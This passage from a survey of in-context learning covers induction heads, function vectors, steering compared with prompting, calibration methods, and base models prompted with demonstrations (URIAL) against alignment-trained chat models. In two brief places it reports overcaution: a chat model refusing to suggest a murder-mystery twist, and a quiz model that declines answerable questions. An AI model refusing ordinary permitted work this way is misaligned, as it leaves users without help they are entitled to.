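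The same experiments tested whether it helps to pick examples that resemble the question, as most people would by instinct. This worked for sorting bank customers' queries, but for geometry, number theory and the detective stories, the most similar examples gave worse results than the least similar ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so the worked solution to one can mislead the model on the other. A reader who found each example correct and relevant would have had no reason to object to the prompt.

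### What happens inside the model

Each attention layer contains several heads, which score and mix the earlier tokens separately. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a kind called induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Mrs Harbottle" and later contains "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Harbottle" more likely to come next. It takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it, so the vector for "Harbottle" now records that it followed "Mrs".
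2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a token that followed "Mrs", finds "Harbottle" and copies it.

A model usually cannot answer by exact copying, because the new question does not appear among the demonstrations. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found how three models of three to four billion parameters sort new sentences into two classes. Their prompts used invented labels, so "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" might be labelled "bar" and a sentence about a pleasant evening "foo". About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of sentences in the same class and copy them. These upper-layer heads are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a word.

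To show that this drives the answer, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in one place and measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, changed the margin by 2.87, which changes the odds by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of the opposite class was much weaker, at 0.23. On this task, then, the models use the same information in an example that a person would, namely the class of the sentence and the label that goes with it.

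Gao and Gao also found parts of the mechanism that a reader would not guess from the demonstrations. The copying starts only once some label has appeared twice. About two dozen other heads counteract the most recent label. Removing them nearly triples the margin but makes the model favour that label, which may be one reason why order matters. The heads that copy labels account for 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class, and Gao and Gao could not get a few of them to replace the rest. They did not study instructions or long answers.

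Other researchers have looked for a single vector that represents the task. Hendel and colleagues (2023) ran a model on demonstrations followed by a question and saved its internal vector at the last token in one layer, which they called a task vector. Then they ran the model on a different question with no demonstrations and put the saved vector in the same place. The model performed the demonstrated task.

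Todd and colleagues (2023) built a similar object, the function vector, from the outputs of individual heads:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Call this average $\bar{a}$.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
3. They selected the set $A$ of heads with the largest effect and added up their averages, so that $v = \sum_{A} \bar{a}$.
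4. They added $v$ to the vector at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations.

If the task was to give opposites, the model then gave opposites even though its prompt contained no examples of them. A function vector represents a rule for turning inputs into outputs, whereas a typical steering vector represents a general tendency such as cheerfulness. It is no easier to read than other vectors. People know what it does because they know which demonstrations it came from and have seen what happens when they insert it.

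Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared twelve models and found that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot performance than induction heads, especially in larger models. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of the heads that respond to a task make the right answer less likely. Switching off those heads in three small Pythia models raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. A head's role can depend on the task, since one group of heads that lowered performance on a number rule helped with opposites.

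Wang, Tse and Zhu found that function vectors mattered for recalling facts, such as a country's capital, but had less effect on tasks that require understanding a paragraph. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the vectors tend to work only when taken from particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that attempts to make them work on Gemma 3 models failed.

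Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) helped clarify how separate examples combine. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, they extracted a vector from each demonstration alone and showed that the vector for the whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of these vectors. An example's weight depends on the other examples in the prompt. If the task is to give the past tense, "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it could also mean "repeat the word", while "sing → sang" is unambiguous. In prompts that mixed the two kinds of verb, 30% of the examples were unambiguous, and they received 61% of the attention. When the researchers stopped the examples from influencing one another, that share fell to 32%. In the quiz, the question about James Cook might similarly count for more than another line about Ludlow, because it is less ambiguous. This is a guess, since the experiments covered only simple word tasks, mostly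 with the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

### How far the text predicts the response

Knowing the mechanism allows some predictions. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve demonstrations to fit a formula for how much attention each copying head pays to matching examples. The formula also predicted the attention in prompts with one example of each class, but it failed on longer prompts. An account that fits one prompt well may therefore not extend to another, even for a two-way choice in a small model.

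The effect of ordinary prose is harder to predict by reading it. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read stories and rated how happy, sad or frightening each one was after every sentence. The ratings followed the plot reasonably, falling when the hero fell into a hole and recovering after a rescue. But the size of the change after each sentence varied so much between stories that the researchers did not try to model the updates from the text. They got good predictions from a linear formula applied to the model's internal vectors, which someone who has only the prompt cannot see.

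The hardest effects to predict are those that demonstrations have on a model's answers about other subjects. Anyone reading the financial advice in Gemini's prompt could have seen that it was bad, but few would have foreseen how it would affect the answer to a question about loneliness.

Reading the demonstrations is therefore a good way to find wrong answers, accidental edits and obvious ambiguities, and to decide what to test. For the four quiz questions, someone should at least ask the model an obscure question from outside English local history and a well-known one from inside it. If it declines both, it has probably become too cautious or picked up the wrong rule, and a demonstration like the one about James Cook is worth trying.

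## Adjusting how strongly a model behaves, and how confident it is

According to the second half of premise 3, people who can read a change can also adjust it. Correcting a single answer in a prompt is easy, but making the model slightly more cautious in general is harder. Researchers use "calibration" both for this kind of adjustment and for the separate problem of making a model's confidence match how often it is right. Demonstrations can change the strength of a behaviour a great deal, though often in uneven steps, but they do little to make confidence more accurate.

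### How a behaviour grows with the number of demonstrations

In the invented quiz, each demonstration of "I don't know" multiplied the odds of a careful quiz by eight. On a logarithmic scale, every demonstration therefore adds the same amount, about 2.1. Real models respond less and less to each further example. Earlier studies had found that the loss on the $n$-th example falls roughly as a power of $n$, so Bigelow and colleagues assumed that the evidence from each new example shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$. Adding this up over $N$ demonstrations gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. Their formula for the probability $p$ of the demonstrated behaviour is

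$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

The left side is the log odds, which are zero when $p$ is 50%. The constant $b$ is the log odds with no demonstrations or steering, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide. The strength of a steering vector is $m$, and $a$ measures how strongly the model responds to it. In Bayesian terms, the steering vector shifts the prior and the demonstrations add evidence.

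For example, suppose $b$ is −4 and the evidence from $N$ demonstrations is $\sqrt{N}$. The last column shows the result of adding a steering vector that raises the log odds by 1.

| Demonstrations | Log odds | Probability | Rise from one more demonstration | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 2.9 points | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 2.7 points | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 3.1 points | 73% |
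| 36 | 2 | 88% | 0.8 points | 95% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 0.1 points | 99% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. An extra demonstration adds 3 percentage points when $N$ is 16 and almost nothing when $N$ is 64. The same steering vector adds 23 points when $N$ is 16 and 1 point when $N$ is 64.

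Adding a demonstration can also change the probability too much. If each demonstration carried four times as much evidence, the log odds would be $-4 + 4\sqrt{N}$, and the probability would go from 2% to 50% with the first demonstration and to 84% with the second. An operator who wanted the behaviour a fifth of the time could not reach that rate by adding or removing demonstrations of this kind.

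To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, with each set covering one trait, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. A model with the trait would answer "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model could not match the trait just by always answering "yes". They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and tested 33 strengths of the steering vector, with 100 random sequences of demonstrations for each combination.

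They then fitted the formula to the results for some steering strengths and predicted the results for the others. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also gave good estimates of how many demonstrations it takes for the trait to become the more likely answer, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

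This is strong evidence for the shape of the curve, but the predictions concern traits and models that the researchers had already measured. To predict a new behaviour, someone would first have to measure it at several points. The formula describes averages over many sets of demonstrations, so the result for a particular prompt may fall above or below the curve. Every demonstration in these tests showed the trait, so the tests don't show whether mixing in counterexamples would reliably produce an intermediate level of it.

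The formula worked less well for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87. It fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well as it fitted the smaller models, but the larger model began to match the traits after only a few demonstrations, which would make an intermediate level harder to set. When steering exceeded a certain strength, which differed between traits, the models' answers fell back towards chance, even with many demonstrations in the prompt.

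### How often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour

The probability in the formula measures how often a model shows a behaviour, not how strongly. For example, a model could say "I don't know" to half of all obscure questions, or it could answer them all with a mild warning, and an operator may want the second. *SAC* (2025) criticises a common way of prompting for personality because it names a trait without setting its strength.

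Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested whether models can make a change of the requested size. They had models rewrite 64 texts, with 32 requests for each, such as "make this slightly more formal". Fixed formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. "Slightly" meant a change of less than 0.2, and "much" meant more than 0.5.

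They separated errors in the size of the requested change from changes nobody requested. Suppose a user wants formality to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, but the new version scores 0.7. The overshoot is 0.1, half the requested change. If the text's length score also rose by 0.3, the text moved 0.3 in the intended direction and 0.3 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the total movement is 0.42, so the unrequested part is 0.71 of the total.

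The median error in size was 0.67 of the requested change for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Vague words like "slightly" may explain some of this error. The median for the unrequested part was no better than 0.72, even for the best model. Telling the model to change nothing else did not solve the problem, nor did more specific instructions. Generating many versions and keeping the best one helped, but required many more calls. Demonstrations might show a model what "slightly" means, but Chang and colleagues tested only instructions.

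An operator can set the strength of a steering vector to any number. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the expression of a trait rose steadily with this number, within a range where the model's text stayed reasonably fluent. But *Persona Dosing* (2026) points out that the same number can produce a different strength for another trait or another model. Operators therefore have to measure the behaviour whether they use a steering vector or demonstrations. With a steering vector, though, they can choose strengths between those they could reach by adding or removing whole demonstrations.

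### Prompts and steering vectors compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts in each test and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

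$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a method could not score well by filling its answers with mentions of bridges and ignoring the question.

Prompts scored 0.894 on average, ahead of LoRA at 0.615. The best steering method, which used gradient descent to find its vector, scored 0.543. A steering vector made by subtracting one average from another, as for the guessing model, scored 0.239. Directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into many simpler parts, scored 0.165. Steering had the benefit of a strength chosen separately for each concept, but with every method, a larger strength made the model follow the user's instruction less well.

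The prompts in this test were instructions written by a language model, with no demonstrations. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, included both. They set targets at three levels of detail. The broadest was a general aim, such as expressing autonomy. The next specified a way of doing so, such as presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice, and the narrowest required exact wording, such as the term "self-authored". The demonstrations were sample questions, each with one answer that met the target and one that did not. Averaged over targets for personality, sentiment and language, Llama-3.1-8B had these scores out of 4, again as harmonic means:

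| Method | General aim | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt without demonstrations | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Prompt with three demonstrations | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Steering vector from averages | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Steering vector found by training | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Steering vectors worked almost as well as the plain prompt for general aims but failed on exact wording. One likely reason is that a steering vector can push a model towards autonomy in general, whereas "self-authored" is a specific series of tokens, which a prompt can include. Three demonstrations raised the average score across all targets by 0.45 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.02 for Gemma-2-9B. For the two broader kinds of target, the first few demonstrations often gave most of the benefit. For exact wording, adding more, up to 16, helped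 less and sometimes lowered the score. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra examples introduce other surface details for the model to copy.

Whether steering or prompting works better also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, probably because an imitation needs facts about the person as well as a general manner.

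Newer research suggests that part of the gap in AxBench came from crude steering methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully, which brought their performance close to LoRA's. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt, unlike popular steering methods, changes the model's internal vectors strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained small models to imitate this pattern, and the resulting steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

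*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests steering only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes a few tokens after it. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token, and did less harm to the model's general abilities. The trade-off between control and harm was competitive with prompting and in some settings better. The paper also proves that, for a single attention head with the other vectors held fixed, changing the vector of one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The match becomes less accurate as the model moves on to tokens with different queries, and generally for longer prompts too.

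Prompting is therefore no longer clearly the best option when an operator has access to the model's internals. It remains the more practical choice for a model that runs only on its developer's server, or for a target as specific as a required phrase.

### Correcting a lean towards one answer

A prompt can also make a model lean towards one answer, whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced this bias in GPT-3 to the model's preference for answers that were frequent in the demonstrations, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, for instance, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The four questions about Canberra, Whitby, Mercury and Ludlow could bias a model in the first two ways, because "I don't know" is both the most frequent answer and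 the last one.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A", and then removes it. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for label $k$ on a real input and $p_k^{\text{blank}}$ is its probability on the blank one, the corrected value is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k / p_k^{\text{blank}}}{\sum_j p_j / p_j^{\text{blank}}}$$

Suppose a model labelling film reviews gives the blank input a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative. It gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4, so the uncorrected answer is positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the blank input gives $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is negative. This makes sense because the model already favoured positive on the blank input, and the review lowered that probability.

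The method needs only the label probabilities and no training. It raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For example, with four demonstrations on a news-classification task, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%.

Later results are less consistent. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that a blank input isn't always neutral. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the model may favour "yes" because the two texts are identical. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) tested the method with eight demonstrations on nine datasets. Average accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.6% for one model and from 66.6% to 63.6% for another. The effect varied widely between datasets. The second model's accuracy rose from 23% to 50% on one dataset and fell from 75% to 55% on another.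 Labelled examples from the task in question are therefore needed to check whether the method helps.

Zhao and colleagues noted that they were not trying to match confidence to accuracy. In the film example, the correction reversed the answer, but the probability of the favoured label hardly changed, from 0.60 for the old answer to 0.61 for the new one. The calculation does not measure how often answers with that probability are right.

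### Whether demonstrations make confidence more accurate

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into groups $B$ with similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_B \frac{|B|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B) - \text{confidence}(B)\big|$$

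Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. The first group makes up 60% of the answers, so the overall error is $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ points.

Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found that the first few demonstrations made LLaMA-7B more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration improved again with eight demonstrations. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) report that more demonstrations usually made newer models more accurate but reduced their calibration error only slightly on average. In a test of when a model should call a software tool, calibration error rose while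 accuracy stayed about the same.

The choice of demonstrations made more difference. Demonstrations similar to the question gave a lower average error than random ones for all four models:

| Model | Random demonstrations | Similar demonstrations | Similar demonstrations, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 points | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
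| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

The correction in the last column uses the demonstrations as a small test. Because the model processes text from left to right, a program can record the model's prediction for each demonstration's label using only the text before that label, then compare the prediction with the actual label. If the model was confidently wrong about several demonstrations, it is probably overconfident about the new question too.

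A simple way to use this record is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This changes only the confidence, whereas contextual calibration can reverse the answer. Choosing $T$ to fit the demonstrations reduced Phi-4-mini's error from 18.3 to 8.4 points. Dhar and colleagues reduced it to 6.1 with CalibFormer, a network of about 600,000 parameters that uses the record to estimate the chance that the next answer is right.

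CalibFormer was trained on the predictions of three other models on ten other tasks, so an operator can use it on a new model without further training. It can slightly worsen confidence estimates that are already accurate. On one set of product reviews, Qwen3.5-9B's error rose from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

Demonstrations are even less reliable when the model has to state its confidence in words or numbers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) added three demonstrations to prompts for three models and reported the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and success (lower is better).

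| Model | Trivia, without | Trivia, with | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The demonstrations helped a little on school mathematics problems but made all three models worse on trivia, where the guessing model needs improvement. A small classifier trained on the models' internal vectors scored much better on trivia, between 0.10 and 0.12.

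Changing a model's weights can harm its calibration more than a few demonstrations do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six models. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but increased calibration error by 13.1. Putting the question in the standard chat format increased the error by another 2.7. The models were trained for general use, so these results do not show that fine-tuning aimed at better calibration would fail.

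If the confidence figures are accurate, an operator can adjust caution without editing the demonstrations. The program around the model could decline to answer whenever confidence is below 60%, and the operator could raise that threshold to 70% if too many wrong answers get through. Changing the threshold allows much finer adjustments than adding another question about Ludlow. For now, this method works best when the possible answers form a fixed list, as in labelling reviews, because CalibFormer needs such a list to calculate the model's probabilities. A question such as who painted an inn sign in 1820 has no fixed list of answers.

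## Demonstrations in place of alignment training

The case for in-context learning assumes that it is strong enough for the purpose (premise 4). One demanding purpose is making a base model act as a helpful and harmless assistant by prompt alone. Developers normally do this through alignment training, in which they fine-tune the model on instructions with good answers and often follow this with reinforcement learning based on human preferences. In 2023, a prompt with three demonstrations matched this training on some models, but it fell behind on most of the stronger models that followed, especially in conversations longer than one question.

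If someone asks a base model who painted an inn sign in 1820, it might reply with more quiz questions. The likely reason, given in *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023), is that web pages often list a question next to related ones without answering it, and a model trained on such pages may continue in the same way.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it did surprisingly well against ChatGPT. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, its first training on general text. Alignment training would then mainly teach it which format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a prompt that shows the format should achieve much of what alignment training does.

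Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-7b with its chat version on 1,000 instructions:

1. The chat model answers, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
3. The researchers record where the chat model's token comes in that ranking.

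The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In one example, the tokens it ranked first included the key answer, "Chihuahua", and details of the dog's weight and length. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models' predictions also matched more often as the answer went on.

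These figures overstate how similar the models are in use, because the base model was always given the chat model's text to continue. Even with that text, the base model's most likely token would have differed from the chat model's about 45 times in a 200-token answer, and any of these differences could have changed the rest of the answer. Words such as "Sorry" and "cannot" can determine whether a model helps with a crime, even though they may count as style.

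Later research has applied similar measures to other kinds of training. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the mismatch between a base model and its instruction-trained version again shrinks as the response gets longer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed Qwen3-14B's predictions less than supervised fine-tuning did. According to *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning also shifts many tokens that concern only formatting and phrasing. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but that the rare exceptions may matter for reasoning.

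### Retrieved and fixed demonstrations

Han's method chooses new demonstrations for every question. A search program compares the question with 9,716 stored prompts, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. It puts the most similar pairs in the context, with the closest match last. About nine pairs fitted into the 3,000 tokens that Han allowed. GPT-4 then compared the answers to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model:

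| Model (13 billion parameters) | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, no demonstrations | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 base, random demonstrations | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 base, retrieved demonstrations | 78.4% |
| Guanaco, fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 chat | 84.1% |

Random demonstrations produced about three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit probably came from showing the model what an answer looks like. Guanaco is a weak comparison because it started from the older Llama 1. Refusals were unreliable, and the model only sometimes declined when a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing. The two closest demonstrations were refusals and the next three were ordinary answers, and Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency.

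Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses the same 1,011-token prompt for every question. The prompt consists of a set of rules and three demonstrations. The demonstrations concern renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole some money. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, lists points in detail where that suits the subject, and ends with a friendly summary. The answer about torture explains the ethical problem, comforts the user and suggests something constructive.

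To test URIAL, they collected 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | No demonstrations | URIAL | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

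The style of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with retrieved ones. The model's safety score rose from 1.57 without demonstrations to 4.29 with URIAL's three and 4.97 with eight, close to the chat model's perfect 5.00, but the eight-example version was slightly less helpful. URIAL also avoided some of the excessive caution of alignment-trained models such as Llama-2-70b-chat, which refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

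Lin and colleagues took these results as strong support for the hypothesis, but they thought coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require training.

### Stronger models and second questions

Only 8% of URIAL's test instructions came from MT-Bench, an established set of 80 two-turn conversations on subjects from coding to role play. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models using URIAL with their officially trained versions on all of MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. Each pair of scores below lists the base model with URIAL first and the trained model second.

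| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
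| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

Base models with URIAL outscored their trained counterparts on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score of the trained 70-billion-parameter model rose by 1.59 points, while that of the base model with URIAL rose by 0.10. Some of this gap may come from the prompt, which Lin and colleagues wrote before the newer models existed, rather than from in-context learning itself. Zhao and colleagues also found that demonstrations chosen for one base model did not consistently help another.

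The losses don't follow a consistent split between style and skill. Llama-3-70B with URIAL trailed by about 3.5 points in coding, mathematics and extracting information, as the hypothesis's critics might expect, but the GPT-4 base model trailed by only 0.8 in mathematics and by 4.0 in the humanities.

URIAL's greater weakness was in the second turn, partly because each of its three demonstrations contains only one question and answer. Adding a follow-up exchange to each demonstration raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. When Zhao and colleagues instead added three two-turn examples to the original prompt, under their own heading, the score rose to 6.71, still a point below the trained model's. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the best result was 6.31, compared with 7.21 after training.

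Adding more single-turn demonstrations did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 for Mistral and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, taken from SkillMix, a set of high-quality instructions and answers. First-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 demonstrations, and second-turn scores fell below those of the base model with no demonstrations. Choosing a single example well helped about as much as adding many. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best raised its first-turn score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. That result somewhat overstates the gain because they used MT-Bench scores to choose the example, but the same example also helped on another test, AlpacaEval 2.0.

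Official chat models have had far more training than a few examples can provide, so Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also fine-tuning the base models on SkillMix. With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning had nearly identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. On the second turn, fine-tuning did better for both models and improved with more data, although every training example had only one turn.

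### What the prompt contributes

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always produced the most probable token, and penalised tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without any demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. It did much worse with more random sampling. The alignment-trained version scored about the same under all settings, which suggests that alignment training makes good continuations so probable that random sampling rarely misses them.

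The demonstrations still help. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, the same base model won 2.9% of the time without demonstrations and 12.5% with three demonstrations from SkillMix.

To find out what the model uses in a demonstration, Zhao and colleagues altered URIAL's three question-and-answer pairs and measured first-turn scores:

| Content of the demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
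|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers of the right category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers of another category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs, which fits the idea that the model mainly picks up a style. But pairing questions with the wrong answers clearly hurt performance, whereas random labels had barely affected older models in classification. A mismatched pair shows the model an answer that ignores the question. The harm grew with more examples, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13 with six mismatched pairs.

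Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, separated URIAL's prompt into its formatting, rules and demonstrations, and tried every combination on Llama 2. The demonstrations mattered most: Llama-2-7b scored at least 4.19 out of 5 with them, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model never exceeded 3.81 without them. Adding the rules to the demonstrations alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. Zhao and colleagues had found that the rules made no difference on MT-Bench, which doesn't measure safety.

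They then tried the prompt on other tasks, and fine-tuned Llama 2 themselves on two public datasets for comparison. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Base model alone | URIAL | Fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | Fine-tuned on 56,000 | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NQ) | 42.2 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 29.4 |
| Use of software tools (T-Eval) | – | 46.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
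| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 3.46 | 5.34 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 6.31 |
| Exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 43.5 | 45.5 |

URIAL did better than the chat model on facts and tools. The result on facts may partly reflect the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first sentence, so a correct answer after a polite opening could be marked wrong. The tool test used only 100 samples. URIAL barely improved on the base model at following exact instructions, which a program can check. It made the two smaller models worse, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 26.5 to 20.6. This is possibly because a model that copies the length and layout of three long example answers will miss a request for a different length or layout.

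Demonstrations mostly influence the start of the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this in a method called PICA, described in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*. The model writes its first ten tokens with the demonstrations in the prompt. The program then removes the demonstrations, and the model finishes the answer without them. To preserve some of their effect, the program saves the model's internal vectors at the markers between question and answer and puts them back in the same place for the second stage.

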